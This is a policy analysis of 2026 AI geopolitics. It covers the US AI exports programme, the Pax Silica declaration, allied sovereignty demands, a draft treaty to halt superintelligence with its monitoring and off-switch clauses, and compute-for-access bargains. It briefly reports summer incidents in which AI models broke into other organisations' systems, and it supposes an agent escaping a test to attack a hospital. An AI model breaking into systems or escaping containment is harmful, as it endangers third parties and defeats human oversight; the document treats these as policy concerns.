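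The International Trade Administration (2026) had received 78 applications by the summer, far fewer than former Commerce officials had expected, according to a Politico report cited by GPPi. On 16 November, the department listed the first 33 consortia under what it now calls the American SI ("Super Intelligence") Exports Program (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*). Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for help with a single deal without offering every layer. As of early December, no foreign government was known to have bought any of the 33 packages.

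### Who needs the programme?

The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argued for such a programme in *An Allied World on the American AI Stack* (2026). It says the market won't put American AI everywhere that American strategy requires. Buyers may not know enough to judge AI's value to them, and sellers of chips, models and applications struggle to coordinate and finance joint offers. Companies also prefer rich customers to strategically important ones. The foundation wants the government to focus on treaty allies and undecided countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America before China can offer a credible alternative.

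This argument is much stronger for undecided countries than for rich allies. Kenya's government may well need a loan and help comparing offers, and a Chinese company may be ready to provide both. Germany and Japan can pay for AI, have their own experts and already buy from American cloud companies.

The same is true of India, according to Chavez (2026) in *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft*, a Lawfare essay. He warns that an official channel could slow sales there and make routine purchases political. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, want the administration to use the programme for economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would make anyway. If the first contracts go to countries that already buy American AI, it will be hard to tell whether the programme achieved anything.

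The main criticism from Pablo Chavez, a fellow at CNAS who used to work on policy for Google and Microsoft, is about sovereignty. Kratsios told Congress that American packages would help countries develop "sovereign AI capabilities with American technology". Chavez calls this control at the point of deployment. The partner decides how to configure the system and which rules apply to its use, but still depends on American companies for the chips, the models and much of the cloud infrastructure.

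Before it opened the programme, the Commerce Department asked industry for comments. Several companies listed concerns that Chavez thinks they had heard from foreign customers. These customers wanted control over their data, compute, models and deployment, and wanted to know when American authorities could access their data and what would happen if Washington interrupted the service. Chavez thinks the American offer may not cover the last two concerns.

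Under the CLOUD Act, American authorities can compel a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the servers are in Lyon. A hospital there could encrypt its files and keep the keys, but a model normally needs the unencrypted record to summarise it. Chavez therefore recommends that countries worried about this keep their most sensitive work with a domestic operator.

He wrote in February, four months before the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed that the risk of interruption was real. He wanted Washington to offer clearer terms for suspensions and a practical way for customers to leave. The administration restored the models without giving allies either of these.

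Chavez also counted nearly 130 government-backed sovereign AI projects in more than 50 countries in January 2026, up from roughly 40 projects in about 30 countries in 2024. He sees this growth partly as insurance against American policy. These countries may still accept American packages, because many of the projects buy American technology. India's programme, one of the most ambitious, runs largely on American chips.

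GPPi is unsure how strategic the programme is. It may be a muddled response to the popularity of Chinese open-weight models, run by departments that disagree about whether to promote exports or restrict them. Or it may be a deliberate attempt to deepen dependence, in which case Washington could make access to its most restricted chips or models conditional on buying American products in every other layer. GPPi suspects the truth is somewhere in between, and warns Europeans not to assume that the programme is mainly about them. Countries such as Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, where Chinese companies already sell a lot of technology, are more likely targets.

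The programme could also create supporters inside allied countries. European companies such as Nokia, Ericsson, SAP and Siemens showed some enthusiasm for it when the Commerce Department asked for comments, because they could sell their products as part of American packages. Mistral would face stronger competition from those packages, so a European government deciding whether to cooperate would hear from national champions on both sides.

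### What members of Pax Silica promise

The exports programme treats allies as customers, while Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain declaration, treats them as fellow producers. Chavez thinks the producer role gives partners more bargaining power, because the United States would then share the problem of keeping the network running. Pax Silica is also the best recent test of whether the three demands stop allies from signing agreements, since many governments had to decide on nearly the same text.

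Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Britain signed Pax Silica with the United States on 12 December 2025, according to the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). After a summit in Washington in June 2026, its members were 24 countries and the EU. Taiwan endorsed the principles in a separate statement but is not a formal signatory, according to Startmag's *All about Pax Silica, the American anti-China alliance for artificial intelligence*. Canada and Mexico are not members.

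The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and contains no numbers, deadlines or penalties. Its members "encourage", "support" and "seek" cooperation on minerals, chips, data centres and investment. They recognise the importance of working together to protect sensitive technologies from "undue access, influence, or control". The most valuable sentence for an ally is probably the one in which members say they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology.

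A government that promises only to endeavour to provide access can still refuse it. The declaration doesn't define a trusted partner or give a member any way to complain if Washington cuts off its access. It also calls for "reducing excessive dependencies" without naming a country. American officials mean China, but a French minister could use the same phrase to justify moving a ministry off American cloud services.

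### How the EU came to sign

In late March, EU governments were due to let the Commission open negotiations on joining Pax Silica, but they postponed the decision. France was widely reported to be the only one opposed. Agence Europe's *‘Pax Silica’ and semi-conductors* (2026) reports that French diplomats disputed this, saying that seven other governments had also asked for clarification and challenged the American refusal to negotiate. The agency's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission to have EU join* reports that governments also wanted to know how Pax Silica would fit with the G7's work, and that some feared the United States might try to divide them.

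France made the most dramatic objection, calling the initiative an attempt to "colonize Europe". It also argued that joining would contradict the plans the Commission was then promoting to make the EU less dependent on foreign technology.

Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative* (2026) reported that member states' ambassadors nevertheless approved EU membership of Pax Silica on 3 June without discussion. One likely reason is that holding out no longer kept the EU united. Finland, Sweden and Greece had already signed on their own, and Italy was reportedly considering it, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact*. The text was also easy to accept because it wasn't legally binding.

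The European Commission announced on 25 June that it had signed the Pax Silica declaration for the EU. The declaration is about giving trusted partners access to the whole AI stack, but one of its members, the United States, was still withholding an important part of it. The American order kept Fable 5 and Mythos 5 unavailable to every European that day. A.J. Bhadelia of the Canadian developer Cohere told Axios that governments were concluding they would join Pax Silica and work with American companies where possible, but "build around what we can't".

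### The November upgrade

The United States then tried to turn Pax Silica into a wider economic security pact. EU governments were concerned about the new text's vague definitions, its language about superintelligence, and the risk it posed to their freedom to regulate, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026).

The argument over the term "superintelligence" could matter in practice. The Commerce Department uses "SI" in the name of a programme that sells ordinary business software as well as frontier models. EU law defines and regulates "AI systems" and "general-purpose AI models". If a government promised to cooperate on superintelligence, its lawyers would have to decide whether the promise covered a hospital's records software, every frontier model or no existing system.

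Ten countries signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November. They were the seven founders of Pax Silica plus India, Qatar and the UAE. Neither the EU nor any of its member states signed. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the declaration sets up working groups on five subjects, including supply chains, technology security and the adoption of advanced AI. It imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

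European concern about regulation probably helped keep the EU out, since governments raised it only days before the signing. But some absent governments may not have been asked to sign. The signing took place at what the State Department called a "Founders Retreat", and Norway and the Philippines, both members of Pax Silica, didn't sign either.

Most of the known objections to Pax Silica and its upgrade are about something other than the three demands:

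| Objection | Who raised it | Which demand it reflects |
|---|---|---|
| It contradicts plans to rely less on foreign technology | France | AI built at home |
| American law could restrict how Europe uses chips and AI equipment | A Chinese academic | Control over deployment |
| It threatens the freedom to regulate | EU governments | Regulatory leverage |
| The definitions are vague | EU governments | None directly |
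| The United States would not negotiate | France and, by its account, seven others | None |
| The United States might divide the EU | Some EU governments | None |
| It takes sides against China | A Chinese academic | None |
| Canada and Mexico are missing | Critics of the American strategy | None |

The Chinese academic is Ding Chun of Fudan University, whom Tao (2026) quotes in *EU joining Pax Silica comes at cost of AI independence*. The article appeared in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, so it is better evidence of what Beijing wants Europeans to worry about than of what actually worries them. Still, a European carmaker with factories in China could have its own reasons to avoid a pact that Beijing regards as hostile, even if the carmaker doesn't care where AI models come from.

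Several of the objections that don't concern any of the American demands are about status. Governments dislike signing a text that somebody else has finished. The UAE, which later signed in San Francisco, has made a similar complaint about American controls on AI. Omran Sharaf, its assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, told Axios that partners should help set the standards "rather than having something that gets imposed". The United States could address such complaints without giving up much, by sharing drafts earlier and accepting a few amendments.

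South Korea signed both declarations despite its $75 billion plan for sovereign AI, so the demand for home-built AI evidently doesn't stop a government from signing a text that doesn't affect its own projects. That demand would matter more if an agreement required South Korea to buy American models or open its public contracts to them.

Pax Silica has attracted much more public attention in the Philippines, where the United States plans an industrial hub the size of about 3,000 football fields. Protesters gathered outside the American embassy in Manila in August, and tens of thousands protested against the hub in November, according to *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026). Most people find little to object to in a declaration about trusted supply chains until it leads to construction. European governments that signed in June may face similar opposition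 once Pax Silica has projects in their countries.

Pax Silica has few projects so far. Jeffrey Bean supports the initiative in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* but lists only a handful of tangible results, including a training scheme with Stanford University and a pilot project in Panama to check sensitive cargo. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, which is less than Leicht's proposed frontier developer would spend in a day. Bean warns that partners will lose interest if they see no clear benefits.

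### Whether the next administration will keep these promises

An ally that builds a data centre for American models needs to keep its access to them for years. If it signs a ten-year agreement in January 2027, a new president will take office in January 2029, and perhaps another in January 2033. If both do, and each has an 80% chance of keeping the agreement, it has a 64% chance of surviving both presidents, assuming Trump doesn't change his mind first.

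The last change of president gives allies reason to worry. The Biden administration published its diffusion framework in January 2025, and the Trump administration abandoned it in May, days before companies had to comply. A government that had spent those months planning its chip purchases around the framework had wasted its time.

Intelsat suggests that American promises can survive a change of president when they are part of a formal agreement. The 1964 agreement included a promise to renegotiate, and a president from the other party kept it. By contrast, the United States offered satellite launches in letters and meetings, and tightened the terms within months.

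American commitments on AI mostly resemble the launch offers. Pax Silica isn't binding, a place on the exports menu guarantees nothing, and the letter that restored Anthropic's models allowed the Commerce Department to reconsider. The administration has also been hard to predict from month to month. It took office determined to deregulate AI, but by this summer it was running what Axios called an "ad-hoc licensing regime".

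Bean thinks Pax Silica reflects a view shared by Democrats and Republicans that the United States should lead in technology, so a Democratic president might well keep it. But a president who supports Pax Silica could still suspend allies' access to American models. GPPi expects any administration to use access to advanced technology as both a reward and a threat for as long as American developers are ahead.

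### What the Democratic Congress could change

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. They will influence Pax Silica most directly through its funding. The State Department said it would work with Congress on the $250 million fund, but Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much Congress had approved or the department had spent. The new majority could provide the money, refuse it or attach conditions. Making the administration spend the money would be harder, since in 2025 the administration withheld foreign aid that Congress had already approved.

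Congress can also demand explanations. House members have sent Lutnick questions about the June suspension, and from January, Democratic committee chairs can summon him and subpoena documents. An ally might learn from a hearing why the order treated Britain like China, and officials who expect such questions may consider allies before they send the next letter. The Senate Appropriations Committee has called for a State Department strategy that covers Pax Silica, though in explanatory material that is not law.

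A law could do more, for example by requiring the Commerce Department to publish its criteria and give treaty allies notice before cutting off a model, except in emergencies. Trump could veto it, and Democrats don't have the two-thirds majorities in both houses of Congress needed to override him. They could instead attach the requirement to a spending bill that he needs, but they would have to care enough about allies' access to risk a government shutdown.

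Many Democratic voters think AI is developing too fast, and a Congress that shares their worry could insist on tighter control of the most capable models. It might pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the government a firmer legal basis for suspending foreign access. In the earlier example of two governments bargaining over how strict access conditions should be, this would raise the American minimum above 40.

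Congress cannot negotiate with allies or grant them export licences. The Senate could approve a treaty that guaranteed access, but only if Trump signed and submitted one. Until January 2029, his administration will decide which consortia to promote, which countries to trust and which models foreigners can use.

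## Agreements on extreme risks and the sovereignty objection

Agreements on access and supply chains settle who gets AI. An agreement on extreme risks would limit how capable AI becomes, or make it harder to use AI to attack a power grid or design a pathogen. A government might be willing to give up more control to prevent a catastrophe than to get a better model for its hospitals. But it might have to give up much more, because every other government will want proof that it is keeping its promises.

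### A draft treaty and what it would cost

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, drafted a complete 15-article treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that nobody knows how to build superintelligence (AI much smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) without a serious risk of human extinction. They want the United States and China to lead a coalition that stops its development, perhaps for decades, but concede that the political will does not yet exist.

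The treaty bans training any new model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations. That is a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act adds safety duties and about a third of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its V3 model. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty allows exceptions for uses such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

| Subject | What a member country accepts | Demand it conflicts with |
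|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | No run above 10²⁴ operations, and none above 10²² without American and Chinese approval | AI built at home |
| Compute reporting | A register of every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, updated at least every 90 days | Control over deployment |
| Monitoring | Continuous checks in data centres, possibly including a remote off switch | Control over deployment |
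| Inspection of suspected sites | Access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year | Control over deployment |
| Changes to the treaty | Amendments that take effect when the United States and China agree | Regulatory leverage |

The limit of 16 chips supports the limits on training. A cluster of that size, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴, so a hidden one would be of little use for training a banned model. But the limit also applies to ordinary users. A hospital that runs a language model on three standard servers with eight H100s each has 24 chips, so its government would have to report them and accept monitoring.

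Scher and colleagues want to stop dangerous models before anyone trains them, so the draft treaty requires joint approval for training but not for release. A country planning a training run of 10²³ operations would have to submit its code and training data, then wait for written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, either of whom could refuse. The treaty's technical body could test the finished model, but the country would not need a second approval to release it.

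An Executive Council would govern the treaty, and at first its only members would be the United States and China. Europeans would have no vote unless the Council chose to expand, which Scher and colleagues anticipate. They had more say in Intelsat's early years, when Comsat needed some European votes for important decisions. The Council would also have to approve every sale of equipment for making AI chips, so ASML would need China's consent to sell this equipment to a factory in Japan.

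Inspections would be just as unequal. The Council must agree unanimously to inspect a suspected site, so the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory, but Japan could not. Only the United States and China would have the right to receive everything the technical body learned.

Leaving would be very expensive. After giving 12 months' notice, a country would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. For South Korea, that would presumably include factories that make chips for phones. Members would also agree in advance not to retaliate if another member sabotaged, seized or bombed an illegal AI project on their territory, provided the action was necessary and proportionate.

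These burdens come mostly from mistrust. Scher and colleagues expect that if countries volunteered lists of their chips, the United States and China would each assume the other was hiding some, so inspectors would have to check in person. A treaty without inspections would be much easier for a parliament to accept, but it would do little to reassure the United States or China, the two governments that matter most.

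The draft offers allies a limit on American companies, which no access deal has done. It would also leave most of the allies' regulatory power alone, since the EU could still set rules for the AI that remained legal. The Council could use the remote off switch only if the United States and China both agreed, which makes it less alarming than it sounds. In June 2026 the American commerce secretary needed nobody's agreement to suspend Fable 5. He would keep that power under the treaty, and the Council's off switch would be added to it.

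An agreement on extreme risks is hardest to reconcile with the demand for home-built AI. Under such an agreement, South Korea could spend its $75 billion on data centres for existing models, but not on training a model to rival the American ones.

### The gap in risk perception

Allied voters would accept these clauses more readily if they feared what the treaty prevents. Experts at the Stanford and Carnegie workshop of 17 June 2026 thought debates about AI sovereignty rarely concern shared catastrophic risks. People in many middle powers and emerging economies worry about dependence, exploitation, concentrated markets and political subordination. They tend to see AI-assisted cyberattacks, biological weapons and rogue AI agents as remote, or as less urgent than getting access to the technology.

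The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is the memo's best example. The US government said it had stopped the models because they might be dangerous, but people abroad mostly discussed its power to stop them. The suspension therefore strengthened the case for AI sovereignty, although it could have been used to argue for a safety agreement.

This finding is expert opinion, and the Stanford and Carnegie memo contains no survey or count of parliamentary speeches to support it. The participants came from civil society, industry and universities. They met five days after the suspension, when almost everyone was talking about the off switch, and before that summer's worst security incidents. The finding probably describes Brazil or Kenya better than Britain, which founded the AI Security Institute and started a series of international summits on AI safety.

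The memo's explanation is still plausible. A minister in a poorer country worried about call-centre jobs has little reason to spend political capital on a treaty about superintelligence. The experts thought this might change if powerful models spread and caused serious harm across borders, such as critical infrastructure failures.

Governments that worry about extreme risks may worry about different ones. In *AI Safety*, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026) collected forecasts from fellows at the think tank CEPA before the September summit between President Trump and Xi Jinping. Kevin Allison argued that Beijing's overriding concern is to protect the Communist Party. Emily Otto saw common ground in the danger of losing control of AI, since either country would try frantically to stop a system that was improving itself in a catastrophic direction.

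### Does sovereign AI make agreement harder?

The first argument against sovereign projects is that they increase the number of governments that have to agree. Suppose any government with a frontier developer can block a deal by refusing to join, and each has a 90% chance of accepting. With two such governments the deal has an 81% chance, but with ten it has only 35%. Real governments don't decide independently, and Scher and colleagues expect that the United States and China could get nearly every other government to join through benefits or sanctions. Even so, they would have to persuade or pressure each additional government that has a frontier developer.

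New developers also shorten the time gained by a pause. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries stopped, someone else would catch up in perhaps two years. If a European project halved its distance to the frontier, a pause by the United States and China would give them only one year before they had to persuade Europe to stop too.

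A developer that trails the frontier can still spread dangerous capabilities, especially if it publishes its models. By mid-2025 companies had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations and had released many of them for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can recall the released models, so their treaty limits only how much further people can train them. A government that funds an open model six months behind the frontier gives its hospitals a fallback, but it also gives the same model to everyone else, including attackers.

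National pride may matter as much as the numbers. A country that has spent billions to catch up will not want to stop just before it does, and its voters may see the limit as a trick to keep it behind.

The case for sovereign projects is that a country without its own expertise has to believe what others tell it. According to Chatham House, regulators mostly lack the computing power and staff to evaluate frontier models, so they depend on what developers choose to disclose. When Britain set up its AI Security Institute (then called the AI Safety Institute), it committed £100 million over two years, which Chatham House says is less than the major private labs spend in a week. Under the draft treaty, a German government that suspected cheating would have to rely on American or Chinese intelligence unless it had its own.

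A country with its own AI developer can also offer to limit that developer's work in negotiations. The naval powers that met in Washington in 1922 bargained over warships they had or were building, and countries without large fleets had nothing to scrap. Chatham House notes that critics of the EU accuse it of regulating too much without having "skin in the game". A European frontier project would give the EU a stake, but this would be an odd reason to build one, because the EU would be spending heavily on AI in order to win concessions for stopping.

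The argument about verification is stronger, but verification doesn't require a domestic frontier developer. Britain tests American models without having built a rival. A testing institute needs skilled staff, access to models and enough chips to run them, all of which cost far less than the $500 billion Leicht estimates for a competitor. The open letter to EU leaders that Uuk summarises asks for the same kind of capacity at EU level.

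Leicht argues that middle powers know less about AI than the governments they want to constrain, which leaves them without leverage or a technical edge in negotiations. This suggests that more expertise would help. He also warns that Washington and Beijing may see any initiative from a middle power as an attempt to catch up. This suggests that rival projects would not help, since a country that proposed limits while racing to build its own frontier model would find that suspicion hard to dispel.

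Most sovereign AI projects are far from the frontier, so whether they obstruct a treaty depends on where it sets its limit on training. A limit of 10²⁴ operations would affect many national champions. A limit of 10²⁶ would affect only a few of the richest developers, but it would let everyone else keep training models that Scher and colleagues consider too risky.

Data centres matter less than models. Scher and colleagues think that inspectors could easily find a site with 100,000 chips, because of its size and power use, and probably one with 10,000. Sites with fewer than 100 chips may be quite difficult to find. One of the EU's planned gigafactories would therefore make verification only a little harder, whereas hundreds of small government clusters might make it much harder.

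### Separating sovereignty, access and extreme risks

ICT4Peace, a foundation in Geneva, published a proposal in July 2026 that tries to avoid the conflict. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026) argues that governments keep trying to regulate AI as a whole when only a small part of it needs a binding agreement.

He divides sovereign AI into three ambitions. The first, control over data centres and cloud services, is mainly about resilience, and he considers it largely compatible with cooperation. He reports that strikes on data centres in the Gulf in June 2026 disrupted banking and transport in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. The second, training frontier models, is more dangerous because competition can make a country less willing to accept outside safety limits. The third, the right to set national rules, is the most direct source of fragmented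 regulation, but most of those rules don't need to match.

The proposal accordingly has three layers:

- A binding agreement covers loss of control over the most advanced systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm.
- Governments cooperate voluntarily on testing methods, incident reports and documentation.
- Each country decides everything else, including procurement, data, content and industrial policy.

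The binding layer would apply to models trained with at least 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations that are also far more capable than earlier ones. The low end of this range is a hundred times the threshold for Scher and colleagues' ban. Stauffacher argues that no country loses much freedom to develop by agreeing to avoid outcomes that would endanger all of them.

He models his proposal on the response to the 2008 financial crisis. Governments agreed on extra requirements for banks whose failure would endanger the global financial system, and left other banks to national regulators. They identified those banks partly by size and partly by judgement. He would similarly combine a compute threshold with tests of what an AI model can do.

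He also insists that poorer countries won't accept limits on AI without access to it. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, countries gave up nuclear weapons in return for a promise of peaceful nuclear technology, and many of them feel they never got their share. He therefore wants substantial early funding for regional computing centres, for free public models such as Switzerland's Apertus, and for adapting open models.

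Separating the layers would remove much pointless conflict. France could prefer French software in its ministries and still sign an agreement on biological weapons. But the proposal is vague about how to verify the binding layer, and verification accounts for most of the sovereignty that countries would give up. Stauffacher puts shared testing methods in the voluntary layer. If a country says that its newest model is below the threshold, somebody has to check, which may require the same access to data centres that makes Scher and colleagues' treaty so hard to sign.

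The banking comparison has a similar weakness. The Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, cannot enforce them, and each country puts them into its own law. Banks also publish accounts that outsiders can examine. The comparison is a better argument for common standards that national regulators apply than for a binding treaty between rivals.

A compute threshold will also become outdated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. A model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would then need fewer than 10²⁶ in a little over two years, and an unchanged threshold would no longer cover it. Stauffacher wants a UN scientific panel to review the threshold regularly. Each reduction would bring more national projects under the agreement, so the sovereignty dispute would return at every review.

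### The prediction that agreements will follow a crisis

Leicht and Chatham House both think governments will do little until something goes badly wrong. Chatham House says a durable system may appear only once the political harm from doing nothing clearly outweighs the burdens of coordination.

Chatham House and Leicht give similar reasons, and Chatham House cites Leicht's work, so their forecasts are not fully independent. Both argue that the United States can regulate its own companies and gains little by letting foreigners help, and that China won't let outsiders examine confidential models and training methods. Leicht adds that engineers have made progress on verification, but that this progress doesn't make verification acceptable to governments that closely guard their best models.

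He expects several small agreements, each about one urgent problem. For example, an AI-designed pathogen might lead to controls on dangerous models, or an expensive arms race might lead the competitors to agree on limits. Heads of government would settle the terms at emergency summits, helped by hastily assembled advisers.

His favourite precedent is the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, which covered one country and one danger. The United States drove the deal, China and Russia supported it, and Iran mostly complied, but it didn't last. He also warns that leaders negotiating in a hurry can do great harm, as he thinks they did at Versailles in 1919, when anger at Germany outweighed expert advice. He therefore wants researchers to prepare short, separate clauses that a leader could accept in a late-night negotiation without accepting a whole treaty.

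In theory, a crisis weakens the sovereignty objection. In Putnam's two-level game, a crisis makes having no agreement look worse, so parliaments should accept terms they would otherwise refuse. A narrow agreement also requires fewer concessions from them. But a crisis helps only if people blame it on the lack of an agreement. If they blame a foreign government or company, they may demand more domestic control.

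The prediction is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can say that any incident that fails to produce an agreement was too small.

### What the events of 2026 produced

| Event | Result | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June | Anthropic made security promises to the US government | The controls are gone, but Washington can restore them |
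| AI security incidents in the summer | The European Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic | It is assessing their replies and may open investigations |
| US-China talks | A dialogue, an incident channel and an understanding about military AI | Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December |
| European push for a global pact | Efforts through the G7, the G20 and the UN | No pact |

The Fable suspension supports Leicht's view that Washington doesn't need foreign help to control American companies. Washington saw a danger, stopped the models within hours and then negotiated with the developer. A crisis that one government can end alone is unlikely to produce a treaty, and the only candidate for an international agreement, the G7's "trusted partners" plan, was about access.

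The summer's incidents, in which OpenAI and Anthropic models broke into other organisations' systems, were harder for one government to contain. The Stanford and Carnegie experts had thought cross-border failures like these might change the debate. The incidents gave regulators and campaigners new arguments but did not lead to a treaty, perhaps because the damage was modest.

*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May to hold talks on AI safety. That was before the suspension and the summer, so these incidents didn't start the process, though they may have made a warning system more attractive.

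China and the US held their first AI dialogue in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit. The outcome was close to what Allison had predicted, which was a working group, a hotline or a framework for talks at best.

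Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the United States and China also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in mid-November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between the two countries on AI control of nuclear weapons. In the same week, the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent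 abroad.

The incident channel may prove useful. However, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements did not explain who would staff it or what would follow an alert. The channel also connects only two governments. If a Chinese agent escaped from a test and attacked a hospital in Frankfurt, Beijing might warn Washington, but Germany would get the warning only if someone passed it on.

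Scher and colleagues describe a possible path to their treaty that begins with steps like these. The early stages include a joint declaration by heads of state, secure communication channels, confidential reports on important systems and advance notice of large training runs. The United States and China have done something like the first two. Neither has agreed to report its training runs to the other, let alone admit inspectors, so what they have agreed so far barely limits their sovereignty.

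This makes 2026 a poor test of whether allied demands for sovereignty block agreements on extreme risks. The United States and China were not ready to accept limits on training or foreign inspectors, and that was enough to stop a treaty like Scher and colleagues' before any ally had to decide whether to accept such limits or Chinese inspectors.

European leaders hope that the new US Congress will help them secure a global pact. Uuk relays a Financial Times report that the EU renewed its push after Democrats won both houses in November. Ursula von der Leyen hoped to raise the subject with the new Congress but expected slow progress. Henna Virkkunen argued that incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in often cross borders and are likely to happen again.

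Her argument suggests that some European officials have begun to talk about shared dangers as well as dependence. The open letter to EU leaders goes further and asks them to support an international Technology Stability Board, which Canada has proposed. The letter is weak evidence of a wider change because it comes mainly from organisations and researchers who already worked on AI safety. They also took care to argue that their measures would benefit European companies.

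It is unclear what the EU would give up for a global pact. It wants more computing power and less dependence on American companies, and a strict treaty might stop it from using that power to train frontier models. The Trump administration rejects international control of AI, and Congress can't negotiate a pact on its behalf. Trump, Xi and European leaders will be at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but Trump and Xi's known agenda is mostly tariffs.

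## Bargains designed to survive domestic politics

A global pact on extreme risks may take years, but allies want dependable access to frontier models long before then. Analysts have proposed four bargains that a government could strike in the meantime with Washington, American companies or other allies.

| Bargain | What the ally commits | What it gets | If the other side breaks its word | Demand it serves |
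|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for access | Land, electricity and fast approvals, at the start | The same models as American customers | The ally can stop the data centre | Control over deployment, partly |
| Contract with a developer | Government custom and stable rules | Written terms on price, timing and capacity | The ally can claim damages, unless the law forced the breach | Control over deployment, partly |
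| Access for security | Stricter security and fewer ties to China | Restricted models for approved organisations | The ally has no good remedy | Control over deployment, at some cost to regulatory freedom |
| Joint bargaining | A promise not to make separate deals | Better terms for every member | Members can withhold supplies | Whichever the members choose to bargain for |

The first three do almost nothing for voters who want AI built at home. All four could also collapse after they are signed if Washington sends another letter like the one in June 2026, or if a party that campaigned against the deal wins the ally's next election.

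### Compute for access

Leicht's preferred bargain is compute for access. An ally brings large data centres online quickly, which eases American developers' shortage of chips for inference. In return, a developer promises access parity in writing. Leicht told the 80,000 Hours podcast that developers would want a big data centre within 18 to 24 months. He thought an ally that offered about a gigawatt, roughly the output of a nuclear power plant, in that time could probably get the promise.

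No ally is known to have signed such a deal. According to Leicht, the UAE could hardly ask for more than the chips. The talks over OpenAI's planned site in Norway, which is now largely a Microsoft project, began before access to models seemed urgent.

Developers may agree readily because parity usually requires little of them. A company with spare chips wants British customers anyway. The promise matters most when chips run short, and its wording matters then because a developer could release a model in Britain and America on the same day but give British users slower service. In *Sovereignty through managed dependence*, a report for the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, Merchant (2026) argues that Australia should approve American data centres only if the cloud companies accept terms on capacity, continuity and price. Australia's published expectations of data-centre developers don't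 yet include such terms for sensitive uses.

Leicht's *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?* would let the host enforce the contract by threatening a shutdown, much like the threat Negele described in his debate with Kaltheuner. Leicht thinks a shutdown would hurt other countries even if the site mostly served local users, because those users would look for inference elsewhere and push up prices. A group of countries with 10% of the world's inference compute would have some of the power that OPEC members have over oil. Hospitals in those countries would also pay the higher prices, so voters might not tolerate a shutdown for long.

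Host countries also compete with one another. Merchant counts disclosed American cloud investments of about $36 billion in India, $18 billion in Japan and $16.5 billion in Australia, so a company that dislikes Australia's terms can build elsewhere in the region. She thinks Australia would get more leverage from hosting the training of frontier models, because American companies would trust very few countries with it.

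### What a year's delay costs

*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), models the finances of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. It assumes that the centre operates for 12 years, replaces its chips every four, and keeps them busy 70% of the time, and that each chip initially earns $10 an hour. Under these assumptions, an American site is worth roughly $10 billion, including a guess at its value after the 12 years. Opening a year late costs it about $550 million, or 5.5%.

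That percentage comes mostly from the model's 6% discount rate, which makes a dollar next year worth about 94 cents today. Delaying the whole project by a year therefore lowers its value by just under 6%, however much the chips earn.

In the model, a year's delay costs more than a doubling of the electricity price ($441 million), the loss of typical state tax breaks ($338 million) or moderate tariffs on servers ($172 million). But this ranking depends on AI computing staying very profitable. If lower chip rents cut the site's value to $5 billion, a year's delay would cost about $275 million, while doubling the electricity price would still cost roughly $441 million.

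The model may also understate the cost of some delays, because in it, a late site buys its chips late. A site that already had its chips but no electricity would at first lose nearly $200 million of revenue a month.

Speed differs greatly between countries. The last column below applies the $550 million a year to each country's lead or lag, and ignores every other difference:

| Country | Months until the first chips run | Compared with an American site |
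|---|---|---|
| UAE | 22 | Gains about $90 million |
| United States | 24 | – |
| Britain | 34 | Loses about $460 million |
| South Korea | 40 | Loses about $730 million |
| Germany | 42 | Loses about $825 million |

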